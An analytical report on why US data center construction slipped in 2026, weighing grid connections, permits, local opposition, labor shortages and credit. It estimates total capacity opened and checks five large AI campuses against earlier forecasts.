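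A gas plant built to power a data center needs a gas supply and an air permit. Project Jupiter in New Mexico still had neither its pipeline nor its permit at the start of December. Nebius was having trouble getting an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey, according to Cleanview. Seven of the nine batches of computing capacity that Nebius had promised Microsoft depended on that plant opening in 2026.

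Building beside an existing power plant avoids the turbine shortage but still requires regulators' approval. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a 760 MW campus next to a Texas gas plant. The state's utility commission approved it in May on condition that the campus can stop drawing power, or switch to backup, within 30 minutes of a request from the grid operator. Federal regulators rejected a plan to send more power directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant to an Amazon campus, and Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer.

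### Whether local opposition stops real projects

*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 US data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The count comes from Relae, the climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) adds that the 16 projects represented $64 billion in planned investment. Local governments formally denied seven and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Johnson's article gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, which is almost certainly an error for $271 billion.

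Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that developers had canceled at least $260 billion of projects that year after sustained local opposition. About $130 billion of that was canceled in the third quarter, twice Relae's total for the same three months. Heatmap considers its figure an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

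Dollar figures are a poor guide to lost capacity. A typical data center building with power equipment but no chips costs about $10 billion per gigawatt. Nebius's chief executive has said that 5 GW would need about $250 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times. At those two rates, Relae's $64 billion could represent 1.3 to 6.4 GW, depending largely on whether developers included the computers in their announcements.

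Most of this capacity was arguably never close to opening. Heatmap says proposals are most likely to fail at an early stage. If a building takes 18 months to construct, a project that lost a zoning vote in August 2026 could not have opened before 2028 even if it had won. SemiAnalysis adds that some developers withdraw and then reapply nearby.

But an early proposal can still be serious, since every finished data center began as an application. A company with a tenant and money can lose a vote as easily as a speculator can. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition among the threats to high-profile projects backed by big technology companies. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, which is too many to dismiss as routine reshuffling.

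The share of contested projects that developers canceled is lower by value. Projects worth roughly $1 trillion still faced opposition in October. If that total excludes the $260 billion already canceled, developers had canceled about 21% of the contested investment. Either developers cancel larger projects less often or officials haven't decided on them yet.

State governments can stop a project at a later stage than a county zoning board usually can, as Texas did in August when it paused energizing large sites. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes that Heatmap's totals leave out some projects stalled by state moratoriums in Texas and New York. Wilden (2026) reports in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that after the November elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity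 faced new political risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Opposition is therefore a strong explanation for capacity that won't exist in 2028, but outside Texas and New York it can explain only a little of the 2026 shortfall.

### The shortage of 439,000 construction workers

Articles about data centers often say that the US is short of 439,000 construction workers. That number dates from January 2025 and comes from a trade group's press release, Associated Builders and Contractors' *Construction Industry Must Attract 439,000 Workers in 2025* (2025). ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, cited The Wall Street Journal for the number and wrongly described it as the shortage "as of November 2025".

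The group estimated how many extra workers the whole construction industry, including homes, roads and factories, would have to attract during 2025. Its model converted expected spending growth into jobs, at about 3,550 for each additional $1 billion, then allowed for vacancies, unemployment and retirements. The estimate was not a count of unfilled jobs at data centers. The group's chief economist said it showed that workers had become easier to find than in recent years.

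Associated Builders and Contractors' *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026) lowered the forecast of workers needed in 2026 from 499,000 to 349,000, a cut of 30%. The group attributed most of the 349,000 to retirements rather than new demand, despite the AI boom. It expected the need to rise to 456,000 in 2027.

A single trade can have a severe shortage that national totals don't show, and data centers need an unusual amount of electrical work. About a fifth of electricians are over 55, according to the same release. The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) found that 81% of firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them. The shares were 79% for mechanics, 77% for heating and cooling technicians and 76% for concrete workers.

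The same survey, which drew 1,830 responses in July and August, is the best direct evidence on what delays construction:

| Cause of project delays | Share of contractors |
|---|---|
| Shortage of their own or subcontractors' workers | 42% |
| Electrical equipment late or scarce | 29% |
| Owner halted or redesigned the project | 28% |
| Government approvals or inspections | 26% |
| Other materials or equipment late or scarce | 26% |

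Labor comes first by a wide margin, but the survey covers all kinds of construction. Only 28% of the firms had worked on a data center in the past year, though those firms also named the availability of workers as their biggest challenge on such jobs. The survey probably understates delays from grid connections and permits, because contractors mostly see projects that are ready to build. A site still waiting for a grid study or a zoning vote may not have hired a contractor yet. The association also campaigns for more training money and work visas, and evidence of a severe shortage supports that campaign.

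Data centers can outbid other employers for scarce workers. Their construction jobs pay about 32% more than jobs on other projects, according to the hiring platform Skillit, whose founder spoke to Scripps News for *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*. A shortage of electricians may therefore delay a school or an apartment block before it delays a data center. But higher pay helps less where several data center campuses compete for the same workers. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* estimates that a 250,000-square-foot building can need about 1,500 skilled workers.

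Georgia is a likely place for this to happen, since it had more data center construction than any other market at the end of June. AJC's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) says the shortage of skilled trades workers limits how fast builders can work. The local survey evidence is thin, however, because only about six Georgia firms answered. About two of them reported more competition for workers because of data centers.

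### Credit, tenants and deadlines

By October 2026, lenders and investors had become more reluctant to finance new developers and neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing power. Hindustan Times, summarizing the Financial Times, reports that shares in CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, lost almost a quarter of their value in a week and that one of its bonds fell to distressed levels. SB Energy, which had never completed a data center, needed $174 billion to meet its contracts and postponed its stock market listing. Nebius had raised only about a fifth of the $250 billion it needed.

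Hyperscalers are less exposed because they pay for much of their construction from their own cash flow. But when they rent, they depend on developers' credit. Munis cites a Moody's estimate that the five largest had committed $662 billion to data center leases that had not yet started.

A delay can itself cause a shortage of money, because some contracts let the tenant leave if the site is late, and lenders rely on the tenant's rent. Anthropic, for example, can abandon a $45 billion agreement with the neocloud Nscale if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner, obtained more time to finish a Texas site but agreed to pay the first $359 million of cost overruns. The changes required about $750 million of additional equity, which a weaker company might not have been able to raise.

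Fermi America couldn't raise the money to build its huge Texas project because it never had a tenant. The company describes the project as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months, according to Cleanview.

A developer's lack of money can also look like a grid problem. The utility Exelon began requiring data center developers to sign agreements with credit obligations and minimum payments. The load it considered highly probable then fell from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to about 11 GW in the second quarter of 2026, TechRadar reports. Some of the dropped 7 GW was probably speculative, but some may have belonged to serious developers who couldn't afford the commitment.

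The credit squeeze of October came too late to explain much of the 2026 shortfall, because buildings due that year needed most of their money earlier. It is a bigger threat to sites due in 2027 and 2028.

### Why looking for one main cause can mislead

In the earlier example, a building took 18 months to construct and its transformer took 36 months to arrive. Suppose the site also needs a grid connection that takes 48 months, and the builder starts all three on 1 June 2025. The site can open only when the slowest is ready, so it opens after 48 months, on 1 June 2029. If the factory delivers the transformer in 18 months instead of 36, the opening date doesn't change.

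Now suppose the builder installs on-site power that takes 24 months. The transformer becomes the slowest item, and getting it sooner helps again:

| Power supply | Building | Transformer | Opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 48 months | 18 months | 36 months | 1 June 2029 |
| Grid, 48 months | 18 months | 18 months | 1 June 2029 |
| On-site, 24 months | 18 months | 36 months | 1 June 2028 |
| On-site, 24 months | 18 months | 18 months | 1 June 2027 |

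The same cut in transformer delivery time saves nothing in the first pair of rows and a year in the second. That saving assumes the on-site plant needs a large transformer. Some generators can supply a campus at medium voltage, in which case the only transformers that could delay the project are the smaller ones beside each building.

The time saved by fixing each problem separately doesn't sum to the time saved by fixing both, either. With the 48-month connection, getting the transformer sooner saves no time by itself. Cutting the connection to 18 months saves only 12 months, because the site then waits for the transformer. Fixing both saves 30 months, so a percentage split between "grid" and "equipment" can't describe the delay accurately. The two categories also overlap when the utility is waiting for a transformer.

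A shortage of workers would lengthen the 18 months of construction, but in the first row construction could take 30 months longer without delaying the opening. If the builder can't order anything or apply for a grid connection without a particular permit or loan, a six-month delay in getting it pushes back every later date by six months.

Such combinations are common in the contractors' survey, where firms with delays named at least two causes each on average. The percentages of firms citing each of the five causes in the survey table add up to 151%, while 74% of firms reported any significant delay.

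### Which cause comes first for which builder

Sources most often name grid connections as the leading cause of delay. Hertz-Shargel emphasizes them, and Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* calls grid connection queues the main reason otherwise viable AI campuses miss their target dates. PwC argues that labor increasingly matters more than the queue. Goldman's researchers named supply chains and labor as causes in May, but most of the canceled or badly delayed projects in the bank's October count had faced local opposition.

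Much of this disagreement comes from looking at projects at different stages. A site with walls and a tenant usually has its zoning and most of its money, so it is more likely to be waiting for workers, parts or the final power connection. A site that hasn't broken ground may still lack all of those and a loan. Goldman's May explanation fits the more advanced sites better, and its October count includes many more sites that haven't broken ground.

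For hyperscalers and their largest partners, the grid is probably the main constraint, with local opposition becoming more important for later sites. These companies can order transformers early and pay more for electricians, but they can't get a new transmission line or a county's consent that way. A survey published by Bloom Energy supports the claim about the grid. Utilities estimated that they were about two years behind the dates hyperscalers wanted, according to Energy Central's *The 2026 Data Center Power Report*. However, Bloom sells on-site power, so it benefits when customers give up on the grid.

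For newer developers, money and tenants probably matter most, because without them a company can't pay deposits for equipment or a grid connection. Wood Mackenzie found that such developers held 39% of the pipeline, often in a few very large speculative projects. The evidence on money and tenants is mostly individual company cases and accounts from people in the market, but it is consistent with Exelon's drop in demand. For builders that rely on on-site power, air permits, gas supply and turbines matter more than the grid queue.

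These rankings are only moderately certain. The evidence for the grid consists mainly of waiting times, the labor survey covers all construction, and the counts of opposition mostly record proposals that were years from completion. None of these sources breaks down the capacity delayed in 2026 by cause. Equipment could still be the main cause of delay at many sites, particularly where the builder already has power and a customer.

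## How much capacity was built in 2026

Sightline listed 12 GW of US data center capacity due to open in 2026. If 30 to 50% of it came late, 6 to 8.4 GW would open by 31 December. Bloomberg's "nearly half" would mean a little more than 6 GW. Sightline listed 16 GW worldwide, and the same range of delays would leave 8 to 11.2 GW opening in 2026, a record even at the low end.

These numbers cover only the projects on Sightline's list, which was far from complete. Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW of new capacity in 2025 in the US alone. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), added 3.9 GW of power capacity that year. That is about two thirds of Sightline's worldwide total, and it's hard to believe that all other companies combined opened only 2 GW. AWS probably counts small sites and expansions that Sightline left out.

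The US could therefore open 10 GW or more in 2026 without proving Sightline wrong, because much of that capacity may never have been on the list. The list isn't public, so Sightline's claim is harder to test than the impression many headlines gave that data center construction was stalling.

### Construction starts and leases

US data center construction continued in 2026, with Cleanview counting a record 11.7 GW of starts in the second quarter and 8.4 GW in the third. Another 4.6 GW started in October, the second-highest total for any month, bringing the 12-month total to 38 GW.

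The capacity started in the third quarter fell because builders began work on fewer buildings, 65 compared with 96 the quarter before. The average size rose slightly, from about 122 MW to 129 MW. But a few campuses can change a quarter's total a lot. Three buildings in West Virginia, Michigan and Abilene made up 1.6 GW of October's starts. If work on them had begun a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been 14% instead of 28%.

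Few of the buildings started in 2026 will open before 2027. Most of those opening in 2026 were started in 2024 and 2025, when builders were starting much less capacity. Cleanview's figures imply about 19 GW of starts in the year to October 2025. If each building took 14 months, all 19 GW would open during 2026. Many large buildings take longer, so 19 GW is better treated as an upper limit.

Leasing figures are an even less direct measure of how much capacity opened. Steele of JLL reported that North American tenants absorbed a record 25 GW in the first half of 2026, double the amount a year earlier. In many property markets, absorption roughly follows the space that tenants move into, but data center tenants often sign before the building exists. According to Steele, tenants leasing space in mid-2026 were contracting for delivery in 2028, and tenants had already committed to 95% of the 66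 GW under construction. If 25 GW had opened in six months, that would have equaled nearly 40% of the 65 GW that Cleanview found operating in the US in November.

Developers can also open more capacity in a market than tenants lease in the same period. In Austin and San Antonio combined, developers completed 1.7 GW in the first half, but tenants leased only 796 MW. Vacancy across North America was about 1%, so tenants had probably leased most of the remaining capacity in earlier periods.

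### What the companies have reported

The largest builders report their spending in far more detail than the gigawatts of capacity they open. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reports that Amazon kept its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Amazon spent $75.9 billion of that in the third quarter and expects a significant increase in 2027, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said in July that AWS was on pace to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026), but that target doesn't show how much of the increase will come in 2026.

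Jassy also said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that nearly 500,000 Amazon chips at the Indiana campus had 398 MW of IT power, or about 0.8 kW per chip. At that power per chip, Amazon's new chips would need about 1.8 GW of IT power a year worldwide, and more if newer chips use more electricity. This rough estimate is consistent with Amazon still opening capacity quickly.

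Microsoft said it added 31 data centers in the second quarter and 24, on five continents, in the third (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). These counts can't be converted into gigawatts without the buildings' sizes.

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, about $5 billion less than it had forecast. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* quotes Jonathan Neilson, who runs investor relations, as saying that some "third-party capacity deliveries" had come late. This is direct evidence from a customer that late data centers affected even a hyperscaler, but the effect was limited, since the gap was about a tenth of the quarter's planned spending. Microsoft now expects to spend $170 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026),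 down from the $175 billion it forecast in July.

Google's parent, Alphabet, spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, D'Innocenzio reports. Meta raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast to $135 billion. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its current fiscal year and the next. Oracle's clearest capacity figure is the 618 MW it reported delivered at Abilene by 10 September. CoreWeave expects to have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, including sites opened in earlier years.

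Spending figures are a poor substitute for the missing data on gigawatts built. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that price, Amazon's $220 billion budget would buy 5 GW. But that budget also covers robots and satellites, and some of the money spent in 2026 pays for buildings that will open later. About three quarters of Microsoft's third-quarter spending went on short-lived assets such as memory chips and storage, so higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more buildings.

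### Five campuses due to reach 1 GW

Individual sites are easier to check. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five US campuses would probably reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Its current site pages give IT power, which has to be converted to facility power before comparison. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a default multiplier of about 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Amazon and Google and 1.4 for other operators. At these defaults, an Amazon campus needs about 833 MW of IT power to reach 1 GW of facility power, and a non-hyperscaler's campus needs about 714 MW.

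The table uses a multiplier of 1.2 for New Carlisle, both 1.2 and 1.4 for Prometheus, and 1.4 for the other three. The latest IT figures come from Epoch AI's totals at the end of November.

| Campus | 2025 forecast for 1 GW | Latest IT power | Approximate facility power | Actual or expected date for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.24 GW | About 23 March 2026 |
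| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.74 GW | By 15 June 2026 |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.89 GW | None projected |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.81–0.95 GW | January to July 2027 |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.15 GW | About 1 November 2026, unconfirmed |

New Carlisle, a campus that Anthropic uses, was about two months late. Epoch AI estimates that five more buildings began operating there on 23 March, raising IT power from 626 MW to 910 MW. It inferred the date from how long earlier buildings took, so the date could be off by some weeks. The campus has almost certainly passed 1 GW, because Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026) lists 1,101 MW operating there in November.

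Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. In January, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling, despite claims that the site had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives 490 MW of IT power in early April and 946 MW by 15 June, so the campus passed 1 GW of facility power between those dates. In November, Cleanview listed it as the largest operating data center in the country, at 1,836 MW.

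Fayetteville fell short more because the forecast was too high than because of a long delay. Epoch AI had called it "borderline" in 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) reports that the last two of Microsoft's four buildings opened in June, and it projects no further growth. Cleanview's figure of 859 MW is close to Epoch AI's. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be their tenant.

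Prometheus had the longest delay. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) shows 368 MW of IT power in January and 471 MW at the end of August. It estimates 676 MW from 30 November, when two gas plants were due to be fully running. At the 1.4 multiplier, the next building takes the campus past 1 GW in January 2027. At 1.2, Meta needs two more buildings after that one and doesn't pass 1 GW until July.

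Part of the slip at Prometheus comes from Epoch AI's decision in April to stop counting five ordinary data centers and a tent building there as AI facilities. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the correction cut the site's planned computing capacity from the equivalent of 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips to 1.0 million. A forecast that still included those buildings would have shown Prometheus reaching 1 GW sooner.

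The date for Abilene covers the original eight buildings, not the expansion that Microsoft took over. Epoch AI first expected the last two buildings in July, then moved the date to November after Oracle posted in April that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) now gives 1 November, assuming the eighth building takes as long as the third did. Its latest satellite image is from July. Oracle has confirmed only six buildings, or about 0.87 GW of facility power.

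Abilene's operating capacity is uncertain. Cleanview's 9 November list of the ten largest operating campuses leaves it out, although the tenth had only 558 MW. Cleanview may have been slow to record the newer buildings, or may divide the site differently. Oracle's statement to investors is better evidence for the first six buildings, but the last two remain unconfirmed.

All of these dates are uncertain by more than a few days. Epoch AI normally assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and sets a later date if cooling or power is missing. It also reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true value for an estimate of 636 MW could be anywhere from about 450 to 890 MW. Cleanview's totals for three of the campuses are similar, which makes errors that large less likely there, though both use satellite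 images and permits and could therefore share some errors.

None of the five reached 1 GW in its forecast month, and the three that have passed or probably passed it did so two to four months late. Those delays are real but much less serious than the cancellations in the April headlines. Together the five now have nearly 6 GW of facility power, more than the 5 GW they would have had if each had reached 1 GW on time and stopped there. However, they belong to some of the best-funded companies in the industry, so they are a poor guide to how newer developers fared.

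### How much probably opened in the US

Cleanview's total for capacity under construction doubled in a year to 58 GW, which implies about 29 GW at the start. Builders began another 38 GW during the year, so they finished or abandoned about 29 + 38 − 58 = 9 GW.

The result depends on the exact figure behind "doubled". It is 7 GW if the earlier total was 27 GW, and 11 GW if it was 31 GW. Some buildings may also stay in the total after they have partly opened, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate covers about November 2025 to October 2026, so it leaves out the end of 2026.

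Known openings add up to a similar minimum. The five campuses gained about 3.6 to 4.0 GW of facility power during 2026, if Epoch AI is right about Abilene and Prometheus. Steele reports that builders completed over 2 GW in Dallas–Fort Worth and 1.7 GW in Austin and San Antonio in the first half of the year. None of the five campuses is in those markets, so the figures can be added to give at least 7.3 GW, without counting Northern Virginia, Phoenix or hundreds of other sites. JLL may count some buildings that were complete but not yet energized, which would lower the total.

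In May, Goldman forecast 13.6 GW for 2026. Jefferies counted 12 GW under construction for the year, which was close to an upper limit for the projects it tracked. A total of 9 to 14 GW looks reasonable. Even the bottom of that range would slightly exceed the 8.5 GW Goldman counted for 2025, so 2026 was probably a record year, though perhaps not by much.

Construction Dive (2026) found a much larger increase, of 124%, in the number of operating data center projects in Cleanview's data between 16 March and 24 August. This figure should not be used to measure growth. Builders can't have more than doubled the country's data centers in five months, so most of the increase must come from changes in what the data covered. Construction Dive took the March count from individual project records and the August count from Cleanview's public website, and could not confirm how Cleanview had later classified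 37 projects with unknown status.

### Effects on the supply of computing

The late openings slowed the growth of computing supply but did not stop it. Epoch AI measures AI capacity in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Capacity at the five campuses roughly tripled, from between 1.5 and 1.8 million units at the start of 2026 to about 4.9 million by the end of November, even though no campus reached 1 GW in the month Epoch AI had forecast. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

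Computing time lost to a delay isn't recovered when the data center opens. The last two buildings at Abilene have 103 MW of IT power each, and Epoch AI moved its estimate of their opening date back by four months. With that delay, OpenAI loses 2 × 103 × 4 = 824 megawatt-months, as much as the full eight-building campus supplies in one month.

AI companies have been renting from competitors to get capacity sooner. In May, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, puts Anthropic's full contract at about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. It also reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October. Google's price per chip is more than twice Anthropic's. Newer hardware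 could explain some of the difference, but Google has many data centers of its own and would be unlikely to rent from a rival if it had enough capacity.

Delays are only one cause of this scarcity, because demand has been rising fast enough to fill even the buildings that open on time. Jassy said in October that customers were taking capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, and AWS revenue grew 39% in the third quarter, according to Amazon (2026). JLL expects vacancy to stay near zero through 2028. Faster construction would have let AI companies run more work, but it might not have ended the shortage.

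The best evidence of finished buildings waiting for electricity comes from Meta's Prometheus campus, where many of the computers are in weatherproof tents, which are quick to build. Epoch AI found that 12 tents in the north of the campus looked complete on 31 August but had no power. In the south, infrared drone video showed heat from four of six tents, and the gas plant beside them was running turbines that make up about 69% of its 200 MW capacity.

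Epoch AI estimates that six of the northern tents started up by 30 November. The other six, which account for about 154 MW of IT power, may have to wait until July 2028 for a third gas plant. That would be almost two years after they appeared finished, though Epoch AI calls the date conservative.

Meta may have chips in storage for its empty tents, or it may have sent them elsewhere or timed its orders to match the power plants. Neilson also did not say whether Microsoft had chips ready for the buildings that were late. Brennan Church of the developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive that the wait for electrical equipment is often 40 to more than 60 weeks. Waits that long could leave chips idle, but there is no public count of idle chips.

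### Data still missing for the full year

The companies' fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027, should show whether Microsoft received the late capacity and how much Amazon spent, but they may still not include the gigawatts each company opened in the US. Year-end reports from JLL and CBRE will show how much capacity was finished in the markets they cover. A full count from Aterio, whose schedules Goldman uses, would be more useful because it could show how much of the capacity due in 2026 opened on time.

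Several large sites could change the total in December. Oracle has not yet confirmed the last two buildings at Abilene, and Epoch AI's November figure for Prometheus needs images or company records to support it. Vantage's first building in Shackelford County was still due by the end of the year.

Even a complete national total would not show whether Sightline's forecast was right. To make that possible, Sightline, now called Currence, would have to list the projects behind its 12 GW and 16 GW figures, with each one's size, due date as of February and status on 31 December. It does not appear to have published such a list for 2025 either, so outsiders can't check the 26% delay rate on which it based the forecast.
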